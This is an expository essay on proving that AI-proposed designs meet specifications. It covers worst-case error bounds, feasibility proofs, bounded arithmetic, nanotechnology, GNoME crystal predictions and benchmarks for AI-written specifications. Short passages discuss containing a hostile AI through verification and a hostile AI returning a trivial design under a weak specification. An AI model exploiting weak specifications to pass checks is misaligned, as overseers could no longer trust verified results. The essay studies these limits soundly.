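$$\frac1N\sum_s p(s)=10^{-9}, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \max_s p(s)=1.$$

The program makes the same mistake every time it receives the same order, so an attacker who finds an order it wrongly accepts will succeed every time they send it. To protect against this, the proof would have to limit the probability of error for the worst order, because a limit on the average is no help. A limit on the average is useful when one charger in 2,000 has a blocked vent, because nobody chooses which customer gets it.

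Dickson asked for an example of a weaker guarantee that would still be useful against a serious threat. Random inspections might provide one. Suppose a plot needs ten separate approvals, and inspectors toss a coin to decide whether to examine each request. If they always recognize the bad requests they examine, the plot gets past all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The attacker can't improve his odds by choosing his requests cleverly. This works only if getting caught prevents him from trying again.

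He also suspected that a 50% guarantee about a synthesizer would require nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%. He is probably right about the harmlessness claim, because without a good model of how a sequence affects people, nobody can prove any limit, high or low, on the risk.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the argument over "guarantee" is about wording. Advocates mean that a result holds if the world model is accurate, and critics often take it as a promise about the world itself. Fetzer and his opponents had the same problem with "program", which could mean either a text or a process running on a machine. The dispute about DNA synthesizers also gets much smaller once people say which claim they want to prove.

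Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann have a factual disagreement about whether people can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful. Hatfield-Dodds considers it "risible" to claim that they can, while Ammann thinks AI will help people build them for fields such as power grids.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed fields to argue that their approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He concedes that these arguments often come from different people. Ammann hopes to contain AI systems that can exploit human psychology, and another critic asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of it. He also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if the solution were to use such systems only for tasks where people can verify the results.

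Successful projects could answer these questions better than further argument. Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet against the approach. In the most useful demonstration, designers would state their world model in advance, prove that a physical system will stay within a limit that ordinary engineering couldn't already provide, and then measure whether it does.

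## From a proof that a design exists to a design that can be built

People who call a design feasible may mean that physics doesn't rule it out, or that a factory could start making it now. These two claims need different theorems. The reader who doubted that Fischer's oracle could help with nanotechnology had noticed this difference.

### Five claims about the same charger

The charger's cooling fins show how many claims the word "feasible" covers. To keep the charger within 50 °C, they must shed at least about 7.33 W per degree, as calculated earlier. Suppose each fin sheds 0.1 W per degree.

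As before, M is the world model and S is the specification. The *factory model* F describes the available tools and materials and every error they can introduce. The object make(r, e) is what the factory produces when it follows recipe r and errors e occur. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Claim | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | M ⇒ ∃d S(d) | Some number of fins is enough |
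| Size | M ⇒ ∃d (size(d) ≤ n and S(d)) | Some number of fins, at most 80, is enough |
| Named design | M ⇒ S(d₀) | 80 fins are enough |
| Process | M and F ⇒ ∀e S(make(r, e)) | This saw, used in this way, always cuts good enough fins |
| Budget | M and F ⇒ ∀e (S(make(r, e)) and time(r, e) ≤ t and cost(r, e) ≤ c) | It does so within an hour and for at most €40 |

None of these claims implies the next. Some number of fins is enough, but the case may not have room for that many. If it has room for only 60, they shed 6 W per degree and the charger reaches 53.3 °C, which is too hot. If it has room for 80, some design that fits will work, but a particular one may not. With 70 fins the charger still gets too hot, reaching 50.7 °C, while 80 fins keep it at or below 48.75 °C.

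The factory may be unable to make those 80 fins well enough. Suppose its saw can leave each fin 5% less effective than intended and break three of them. In the worst case, the remaining 77 fins shed 77 × 0.095 = 7.315 W per degree, and the charger reaches 50.04 °C. With a saw that never breaks more than two fins, the worst case is 49.85 °C, so the process claim is true. If each fin takes up to 36 seconds to cut, 80 fins take up to 48 minutes. At €40 an hour, that costs up to €32, which may be more than buyers will pay for a charger.

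A *proof of existence* shows that some object meets the specification, whether or not it shows which one. A *proof of feasibility* shows, relative to a world model, that people can make the design with stated means, time and cost. The arithmetic about the better saw was a small proof of feasibility, and a proof checker would have no more trouble with it than with the proof about temperature. Feasibility is therefore not beyond proof in principle. The general theorem is

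$$M \wedge F \;\Rightarrow\; \exists r\,\forall e\,\bigl[S(\mathrm{make}(r,e)) \wedge \mathrm{time}(r,e)\le t \wedge \mathrm{cost}(r,e)\le c\bigr].$$

The order of ∃r and ∀e matters because the factory has to choose its recipe before anyone knows which errors will occur. If the order were reversed, the formula would mean only that for each set of errors, some recipe works, which could be true even if no single recipe worked for every set.

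A recipe can include an inspection. If the factory throws away every set of fins with more than two broken, it can keep using the old saw, and the theorem covers every charger that leaves the factory. But if the old saw ruins half of the sets, the factory has to cut about two sets for every charger it sells, which doubles the cost of the fins.

Chipmakers already use something close to a factory model. A chip factory gives its customers design rules, such as the smallest gap it allows between two wires, and software checks every layout against them. If a layout passes, the factory can usually make it and predict what share of the chips will work. But the factory developed these rules through years of test runs, and nobody has done the equivalent work for most new kinds of object.

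### Codes that engineers could not use for decades

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that good codes for noisy communication exist, but engineers took 45 years to come close to his limit with practical ones. Suppose that a line flips each bit it carries with probability p. A *code* assigns each message a longer string of bits, its *codeword*, so that the receiver can recognize the message even after some flips. Shannon proved that the line has a *capacity*,

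$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is the largest number of message bits it can reliably carry per transmitted bit. If the line flips 11% of bits, C is almost exactly one half.

His proof averages over all possible codes instead of constructing one. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible messages and each gets a codeword of 1,000 random bits. The line will flip about 110 of those bits and very rarely more than 140, so the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 140 places. Fewer than 2⁵⁸⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings are that close. The chance that a given wrong codeword is among them is therefore less than 2⁵⁸⁴/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴¹⁶. There are about 2⁴⁰⁰ wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them causes confusion is below 2⁻¹⁶, or about one in 65,000. Adding the rare cases of more than 140 flips still leaves an average error rate well under 1%.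 At least one code must do no worse than the average, so its error rate is also under 1%.

Finding a good code was easy. At least nine codes in ten have an error rate no more than ten times the average, so a code chosen by tossing coins would probably be good. But engineers had no practical way to decode it, because the receiver would have to compare every incoming string with about 10¹²⁰ codewords, and no computer could store the list.

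Researchers spent the following decades looking for codes with enough structure to decode quickly. Robert Gallager described a very good family of codes in the early 1960s, but decoding them took more computation than computers of the time could handle, and most people forgot about them. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented *turbo codes*, in which two simple decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of each bit. These codes came within a decibel of Shannon's limit. Other researchers then rediscovered Gallager's codes, which faster computers had made practical.

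Shannon's theorem was useful long before that, because engineers could use it to see how much room for improvement they had. A proof that a better design exists can be useful for the same reason, even if it contains no design.

### Constructive proofs and the programs inside them

A proof can also show that something exists by splitting into cases, without determining which case holds. For example, we can prove that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. If c is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If c is irrational, then a = c and b = √2 works, because c raised to the power √2 is (√2)² = 2. The proof shows that one of these pairs works, but not which one.

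A *constructive* proof supplies an example. To prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, it could give a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, because √2 raised to that power is the square root of 9, which is 3. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) explains that in constructive logic a proof of "A or B" must establish one of the two, and a proof of existence must provide an instance. A constructive proof that every x has a suitable y therefore contains a method for finding y from x. Some proof assistants can turn that method into a working program, a process called *program extraction*.

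Suppose someone proves constructively that every list of numbers has a sorted version. An empty list is already sorted. A longer list can be sorted by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest, and inserting the first number where it belongs. The program extracted from this proof sorts 20 numbers with at most 190 comparisons. Another constructive proof of the same theorem might go through the list's arrangements one by one until it reaches a sorted one. The program extracted from that proof could need to try 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, arrangements of the same 20 numbers, which is too many to be practical.

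Mathematicians who use Lean rarely limit themselves to constructive logic. The three standard axioms behind the Riemann proof include an axiom of choice, which lets a proof use an object without giving a method for finding it. An engineer should therefore ask an AI system for both a design and a proof that it meets the specification. If she can get only proofs that a design exists or that none does, she can still recover the design with Fischer's series of questions.

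A program that can test candidate designs can in principle find one that works, if one exists, by trying them one after another. A proof of existence guarantees that this search will end, but not that it will end soon. According to *Witnessing Flows in Arithmetic* (2024), one general method extracts an algorithm from a proof in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, but the algorithm may take a huge amount of time to run.

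### What Parikh and Buss proved about existence

Proofs from weaker axioms can reveal more about the objects they prove to exist. Parikh, in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), begins with the number

$$67^{\,257^{729}}.$$

The number takes only a few symbols to write this way, but in full it would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁷ digits. Parikh takes up the older question of what it means to say that the full version exists when nobody could ever produce it.

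Parikh responded by weakening the axioms. Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that he kept addition and multiplication but restricted induction, the rule for proving something for every whole number by going from each number to the next. His system allows induction only on *bounded* formulas, in which each "for every" or "there is" covers only numbers up to a stated limit. Logicians now call this system IΔ₀.

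Parikh's theorem concerns a bounded formula A(x, y) with no other free variables. If IΔ₀ proves that every x has a y with A(x, y), then for some fixed numbers k and ℓ it also proves

$$\forall x\,\exists y\,\bigl(y < x^k+\ell \;\wedge\; A(x,y)\bigr).$$

Here x is a specification written as one long number, and y is a design written the same way. If k is 3 and ℓ is small, a specification of 1,000 digits has a design of at most about 3,000 digits. This limit holds because a proof of existence in IΔ₀ yields a formula for y, and no formula available in IΔ₀ grows faster than a polynomial. IΔ₀ can't prove that 2ˣ exists for every x, because 2ˣ eventually exceeds xᵏ + ℓ whatever k and ℓ are.

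Parikh's theorem therefore puts a bound on the size of a design that has been proved to exist, but it doesn't identify the design. Finding it could still mean searching about 10³⁰⁰⁰ numbers of up to 3,000 digits. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to show that if a certain claim about shallow neural networks can be proved in a weak arithmetic, then such networks of moderate size must exist. It also notes that the argument gives no way to construct them.

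Buss (1985), in *The Polynomial Hierarchy and Fragments of Bounded Arithmetic*, introduced systems of arithmetic with closer ties to computation. In one of them, S¹₂, induction goes from half of a number to the number itself, so it reaches a million in about 20 steps instead of a million. It also applies only to properties in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates. As *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) and *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) explain, proofs in this system come with fast programs. If S¹₂ proves that every x has a y satisfying such a property φ, then some polynomial-time program f finds one:

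$$S^1_2 \vdash \forall x\,\exists y\,\varphi(x,y) \quad\text{implies}\quad \varphi(x,f(x))\ \text{is true for every } x.$$

Primality testing illustrates how strong this result is. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a correct polynomial-time primality test. Given 8,051, the test reports that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't produce the factors 83 or 97. If S¹₂ could prove the test correct, it could prove that every x greater than 1 either passes the test or has a smaller factor y greater than 1. By Buss's theorem, some polynomial-time program would then find that factor. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody having such a program. So if factoring is as hard as most experts think, S¹₂ can't prove the test correct.

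Polynomial time can still be too long in practice. Ladha and colleagues give the example of linear programs, which we used earlier to plan a factory's output. In one early polynomial-time method, the number of steps grew roughly as n⁴, where n is the number of variables, which was too slow for practical use. Later methods reduced this to about n²·³⁸. With a million variables, and ignoring other factors, the early method would take 10²⁴ steps and the later ones about 2 × 10¹⁴.

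These theorems are of little help with a single charger because they describe how size and running time grow over an infinite family of problems. For any one problem, the constant ℓ could be larger than any design anyone would consider. Also, y is always a number, so a program might quickly print the file for a molecular gear that no existing tool can build.

### Designs that physical law permits

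In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler analysed designs for gears, bearings, computers and whole factories with parts a few nanometres across. Machines would build them by bringing reactive molecules together at precisely chosen places. His analysis is relevant here partly because Fischer and Yudkowsky both consider nanotechnology a possible route to a pivotal act.

Drexler calls his method *exploratory engineering*. The engineer asks what known physical law permits. She picks designs simple enough to analyse, even if better ones exist, and leaves large margins for anything she can't calculate precisely. She doesn't need to know how to build the designs with today's tools. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903 when he worked out how fast a rocket could go with a given amount of fuel, more than fifty years before a rocket reached orbit.

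Here is the kind of calculation involved. Heat makes everything jitter, so a tiny mechanical arm might miss the atom it is aiming for. If the arm resists displacement like a spring of stiffness k, its typical displacement at temperature T is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{k_BT}{k}},$$

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Heat alone would therefore rarely make this arm miss. The result holds for any arm of that stiffness, but it leaves open whether the molecule at the tip would react as intended and how anyone would build the arm.

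*Nanosystems* uses calculation rather than formal proof to argue that its detailed designs would work under a model of physics. Its last chapters discuss possible ways to develop the means of building them from existing chemistry, but don't give a recipe. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that a reaction depends on many atoms around the reacting pair, and that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to control them all. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already build proteins under the control of molecular machines. Cells are good evidence that programmed assembly is possible in water with biological molecules, but weaker evidence that it could make diamond gears in a vacuum.

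The US National Research Council assessed molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report found that people could make theoretical calculations but couldn't reliably predict which reactions such systems could eventually carry out, what their error rates, speed and efficiency would be, or what the best research path would be. It did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that would connect the abstract models to demonstrations. Twenty years later, nobody has publicly demonstrated a factory of the kind Drexler described.

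Much of the difficulty is time. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. An arm placing a million atoms per second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram, so doing it in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms. If each arm could build another, 44 doublings starting from one arm would produce enough. Proving that one arm works would therefore be far from proving feasibility. A proof of feasibility would also have to cover how arms copy themselves and how errors build up from copy to copy.

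### GNoME's predicted crystals

AI systems have already proposed many physical designs that are much simpler than gears or factories. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicts arrangements of atoms that could form stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known ones. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when also compared with each other, which brought the total number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000.

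A crystal is stable, in the sense used here, if no mixture of other crystals containing the same atoms has lower energy. Suppose that elements A and B have energy 0 on their own and that the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. A new crystal, A₃B, has to be compared with a mixture of A and AB in which half of the atoms are in AB, which averages −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.53 eV per atom, it is stable. Now suppose someone discovers A₂B, which has an energy of −0.8 eV per atom. A mixture of A and A₂B with three quarters of its atoms in A₂B averages −0.6 eV per atom, so A₃B is no longer stable. GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 supposedly stable crystals in this way, and future discoveries could displace GNoME's, because a crystal can be compared only with competitors that are already known.

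GNoME's neural networks estimated the crystals' energies, and the team checked the promising candidates with density functional theory, a standard approximate method in quantum physics. When the team repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate version of the method, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. Dividing 736 by 381,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

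However, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. More than 18,000 of the predicted crystals contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. The chemists also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to the structure of a known compound.

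Cheetham and Seshadri's main technical objection is that GNoME's calculations treat crystals as if they were at absolute zero, where atoms settle into whichever arrangement has the lowest energy. Laboratories heat their ingredients, and heat favours disorder. One predicted crystal, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, orderly positions. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the two elements to mix at random because they are so similar, which would give a variant of a known structure.

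If the two elements are equally likely to occupy each position, disorder lowers the free energy by k_BT ln 2 per position, or about 0.076 eV at 1,000 °C. Two of the five atoms in the formula sit in such positions, so the average is about 0.03 eV per atom. The ordered crystal is stable at that temperature only if its energy is lower than the disordered crystal's by more than this amount. GNoME's networks predict the calculated energies to within about 0.011 eV per atom on average, but those calculations leave out the effect of disorder, which is almost three times as large as that error.

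### The attempt to make them

A group at Berkeley built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders, then analyses the products. The group took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. In November 2023 it reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" with the analysis, according to Chemistry World.

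The A-Lab identifies its products by powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a ground-up sample in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software looks for crystals that would give a similar pattern. Different crystals can give nearly the same pattern, so a good fit to the target isn't enough. A chemist also has to rule out known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for all the claimed successes in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. They thought about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets.

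The A-Lab's team later reanalysed the patterns by hand. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and classes the other four as inconclusive. It removes one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

This leaves 36 compounds out of 57 targets, or 63%. The corrected text of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) now reports this figure. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if the product is partially disordered, so some of their remaining disagreement with Leeman and colleagues is about what the target was. Many samples also contained prominent by-products. Even so, a robot that makes most of its targets in under three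 weeks is impressive, whether or not the compounds were new.

The A-Lab's failures are more informative about the step from a named design to a process for making it. Only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. The first route to one calcium iron phosphate passed through intermediate compounds that had very little energy left to release by turning into the target. The target's stability was the same whichever route was used, but a route through a different intermediate left almost ten times as much energy to release, and the yield rose by about 70%.

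The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. The team blamed slow reactions for 11 of these failures, an ingredient that evaporated for one, and a product that turned to glass for another. Three more targets probably had errors in their calculated energies, and the team should have expected the last one to fail. Two of the slow reactions succeeded once people reground the powder and heated it further, which the robot could not do. Better tools and recipes had made the process claim true for those two designs, which were unchanged.

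The team also found no clear link between how stable a target was and whether the A-Lab could make it. But they had chosen only targets that were stable or very nearly stable, so this doesn't mean stability is irrelevant.

Nobody formally proved any of these predictions, but a proof would have changed little. A checker could confirm that, under the rules of the calculation, no mixture in the database has lower energy than TbSmSeO₂. Even with that theorem proved, the atoms could still mix at random in the furnace, or an ingredient could evaporate. Proving that a recipe works would require a model of the manufacturing process that covers reaction speeds, evaporation and disorder, with a bound on the error in each.

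### Predicting what a laboratory can make

Chemists don't yet have such a model. According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), existing methods for predicting whether a crystal can be made are unreliable, and building accurate predictions into the design process is still an unsolved problem.

Some of these methods show promise. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues trained a model to score how easily a laboratory could make a compound, and used it to pick candidates from GNoME and other databases. In three days, they tried to make 16 of these and succeeded with seven. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites two compounds that its model scored highly and other groups reported making in 2025. But two successes picked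 out afterwards are weak evidence without a count of the high-scoring compounds that people tried and failed to make.

In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped 167,500 recorded crystals by structural similarity and measured how often later crystals fell into groups that already existed in 2010. About 61% of the crystals that people later made did, compared with 36% of a public sample of GNoME's predictions and 36% of the theoretical crystals in the Materials Project, many of which were proposed without AI. So GNoME's predictions are unusual because they were calculated rather than made, and the use of AI seems to matter little.

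A crystal unlike any that chemists have made may be harder to make, but it may also be what someone looking for a new superconductor wants. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a predicted crystal's distance from known ones only to decide what to try first. They propose that an automated laboratory try to make a sample of predicted crystals at varying distances and record how often it succeeds. Nobody has yet collected the data needed to convert distance into a probability of success.

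Even if a crystal can be made, it may not be useful. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a robotic search for battery liquids that conduct well. The researchers then tested the resulting liquids in complete battery cells, because a liquid can conduct well and still make a poor battery. The liquids would have met a specification that required only high conductivity before anyone built a cell.

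## Whether a specification can say what is wanted

A specification rules out every design that fails a stated condition and leaves the designer free in everything else, so a battery liquid chosen only for its conductivity can still make a poor battery. Human engineers use habit and common sense to supply requirements that the specification omits, such as that a charger should charge. An AI system that searches for any design with a valid proof may not consider these unstated requirements at all.

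### A charger that never charges

So far the charger's specification has been a single condition, that it never gets hotter than 50 °C. A sealed plastic box with nothing inside meets this condition, since it gives off no heat. Further requirements remove the box and then some less obvious failures:

| Requirement added | Bad design it removes | Bad design that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The charger never exceeds 50 °C | One with too few fins | An empty plastic box |
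| It fills the battery within four hours | The empty box | One that keeps pushing in current after the battery is full |
| The battery stays within its maker's limits | The one that overcharges | One with beryllium fins, which give off poisonous dust when cut |
| Every material is on an approved list | The one with beryllium fins | One that catches fire if a single part fails |
| If any one part fails, the charger switches off safely | The one that catches fire | One with a part that burns out in the first second |

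The last row shows how an exception can reopen a loophole. A charger with a broken part often can't fill a battery in four hours, so the specification has to excuse it from charging and require only that it switch off safely. But then a charger with a part that burns out at once meets every requirement, because it would fill the battery if the part lasted and it switches off safely when the part breaks. In practice it is as useless as an empty box. To exclude it, someone has to limit how often parts may fail, which means adding failure rates to the world model.

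Even a demanding specification allows an enormous number of designs. Suppose a million-bit file describes each design, so there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible files. If only one in a billion passes, about 2 to the power of 999,970 remain. Most differ in harmless ways, such as the position of a screw, but nobody could read them all to confirm that none is dangerous.

Fischer's method removes the AI's choice among these designs but does not strengthen the weak specification. If the 50 °C limit is the only requirement and shorter designs come first, an honest AI and a hostile one would both return something like the empty box.

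### Too weak, too strong, or both

Most research on faulty specifications concerns software, where testing takes little effort. A program's specification usually has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which relates the output to the input. For the charger, "the air is at most 35 °C" is a precondition and "it never exceeds 50 °C" is a postcondition.

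Write φ(i, o) when the postcondition accepts output o for input i, and G(i) for the set of outputs that people would actually want. A correct postcondition satisfies two conditions for every permitted input:

$$o \in G(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(i,o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad o \notin G(i) \Rightarrow \lnot\varphi(i,o).$$

A postcondition should accept every good answer and reject every bad one. It is too strong if it rejects good answers and too weak if it accepts bad ones. Researchers often call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which.

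A specification can be too weak and too strong at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a small program that swaps capital and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. An AI wrote a postcondition that required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter. This allowed a program to turn "a" into "Q", or to return anything for "B". The precondition also excluded characters such as "+", which the program should handle. The verifier reported no errors because the program met this specification.

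The deeper difficulty is that G(i) exists only in people's heads. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that validating specifications is the central bottleneck for reliable AI-written code, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], or to drop every number that appears more than once, giving [1, 3, 4], and a proof about either version would be equally valid.

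### Testing the specification itself

One easy test of a specification is to check whether a trivial answer satisfies it. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

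Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, automated a test of this kind. Their system, LeetProof, takes an input whose right answer is known and searches at random for a different answer that the postcondition also accepts. One task was to decide whether an array is a rotation of a sorted array. The draft postcondition restricted only the answer "true", so a program that always answered "false" would have passed. The search found this flaw before any program existed. However, the test works only when each input has a single right answer, which is true of many programming exercises but not of chargers.

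A proof can also succeed trivially because its assumptions contradict each other. If a typing error makes the world model require fins that shed at least 8 W per degree and at most 6 W, no charger fits the model. Every statement about the chargers that fit it is then provable, including both "they never exceed 50 °C" and "they always exceed 50 °C". An example that satisfies all the assumptions, even a tiny abstract one, shows that they are consistent. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) used a program to find such an example for each of three proofs. Consistent assumptions can still be false of every real device.

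Engineers can also test a specification on deliberately broken designs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, includes such tests. One task is to remove the element at a given position from a list. Removing the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should leave [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has to reject [1, 2, 4] (too short), [2, 2, 4, 5] (an earlier element changed) and [1, 2, 4, 4] (a later element changed). For a charger, an engineer could delete the fuse or half the fins from the design file and confirm that the specification rejects the result.

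Tests like these cover only the failures that somebody thought to introduce, and their scores can be misleading. In the letter-swapping task, the verifier rejected one broken program only because it couldn't prove a fact about ranges, so even an empty specification, which requires nothing, scored 0.09 in *Spec-Harness*.

Sometimes the best test is to ask the user. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has an AI write several programs for the same request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" has ruled out repeats without reading any logic. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. But if all the programs contain the same misunderstanding of the request, their outputs won't differ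 on that point and TiCoder won't ask about it. Users also have to recognize a bad answer. Anyone can reject an empty box as a charger, but few people could spot an error in a drawing of a molecular machine.

Comparing a specification with known good designs helps show whether it is too strong. If a charger that has worked well for years fails the specification, someone should find out why. An existing design can also replace the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents rewrote programs to improve their performance and proved that each new version gave the same outputs as the old one. They succeeded on 156 of 189 targets from VERINA. Nobody had to write a specification, but any error in an old program's output would survive in the new one. The method also requires a working design to copy, which nobody has for a molecular factory.

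Finally, two people can write specifications independently and have a prover look for differences. Any difference means that at least one specification is wrong or the request was ambiguous. Even if the specifications agree, both people may have made the same mistake.

### How AI systems have done since 2025

When Ye and colleagues released VERINA in May 2025, they asked models for a program, a specification and a proof for each task. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but found only 4.9% of the proofs in one attempt.

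Models have improved a great deal since then. *P³* (2026) reports that agents given VERINA's specifications produced a program with an accepted proof for up to 74.6% of the tasks. Some of these programs would be useless in practice because they take exponential time, which the specifications don't forbid.

Feng and colleagues assessed the specifications that LeetProof wrote for 188 of the tasks and judged that 97.4% captured what the description required. They found that 150 were equivalent to VERINA's own, 33 differed in defensible ways, two were stricter than necessary and three were wrong. The three wrong ones put false limits on unusual cases, and random testing missed the errors because all the test cases fell within those limits.

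*CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 tasks, sets a stricter test. A model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the hidden specifications by hand because some earlier benchmarks had specifications so weak that a program could pass by always returning zero. Each took about 25 minutes to write and 15 to review. The best systems tested solved one of the 161 tasks.

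A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer AI agents on CLEVER. The best agent solved 59 tasks by the original criterion. But the agents flagged many of the hidden specifications as wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted that 80 of the 161 were flawed. Random testing by Feng and colleagues had found problems in only 18 entries, which suggests that such testing can miss many flaws.

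One common error was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the charger, this error would change "if the air is at most 35 °C, the charger stays within 50 °C" to require that the air never exceed 35 °C, which no charger can guarantee. Other flaws made the specification too weak, and proofs were a poor way to find them. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 of the entries with flawed specifications.

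Equivalence was also an imperfect test. Thirteen task descriptions had more than one reasonable interpretation, but the benchmark accepted only one. In two other cases, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the hidden one even though no program could satisfy either. When Sosso and colleagues instead accepted any valid specification, Claude succeeded from start to finish on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The agents judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

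In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) instead gave the models the specifications. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. At least one model succeeded on 27% of the tasks tested in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. When the researchers inspected a random sample of the successes, they found that the specifications were too weak in about 9% and badly translated from another language in a further 15%. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the checker had accepted a proof of something other than what the original task required.

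Newer models can solve nearly all the tasks in some tests of proof-writing. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks selected from VeriSoftBench, although only 89 of its solutions met a stricter rule about axioms. Whole software projects remain harder, and the best agent in *Vero* (2026) completed 27 of 43.

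*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 ran an existing system for writing verified programs, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of short tasks, but the proof was tied to a condition or function that the specification defined in only 1.9%. The other programs may still be correct, and some of their proofs may be meaningful, because a program can state a useful condition in another way. But the 99.1% acceptance rate is little evidence that the programs do what anyone wanted.

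### What makes something easy to specify

A specification for sorting numbers needs only two conditions. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together, these conditions allow exactly one output for each input. Without the second, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

A circuit for adding numbers is similarly easy to specify, because arithmetic already defines the right answer. Network protocols have official descriptions. Lahiri reports that a system called 3DGen has used AI to turn the descriptions of 20 standard formats into formal specifications, from which other software generates programs that read the data correctly. The specification of a secure protocol must also describe possible attacks. ARIA considers this manageable when attackers can only send data.

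Even simple-looking requests in these fields can involve hard problems. One CLEVER task is to find the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence. Nobody knows whether the sequence contains infinitely many primes, so nobody can prove that a program will always find the next one. Still, everyone agrees on what a correct answer would be.

A molecular machine is harder to specify because it does more than produce an output. A machine that assembles the right part may also shed heat, release stray molecules or gradually damage itself, and the specification has to cover every side effect that matters. Engineers know to require a fuse in a charger because many earlier appliances caught fire, but they have no comparable experience with molecular factories. A detailed simulation would help only if they knew which of its results to worry about.

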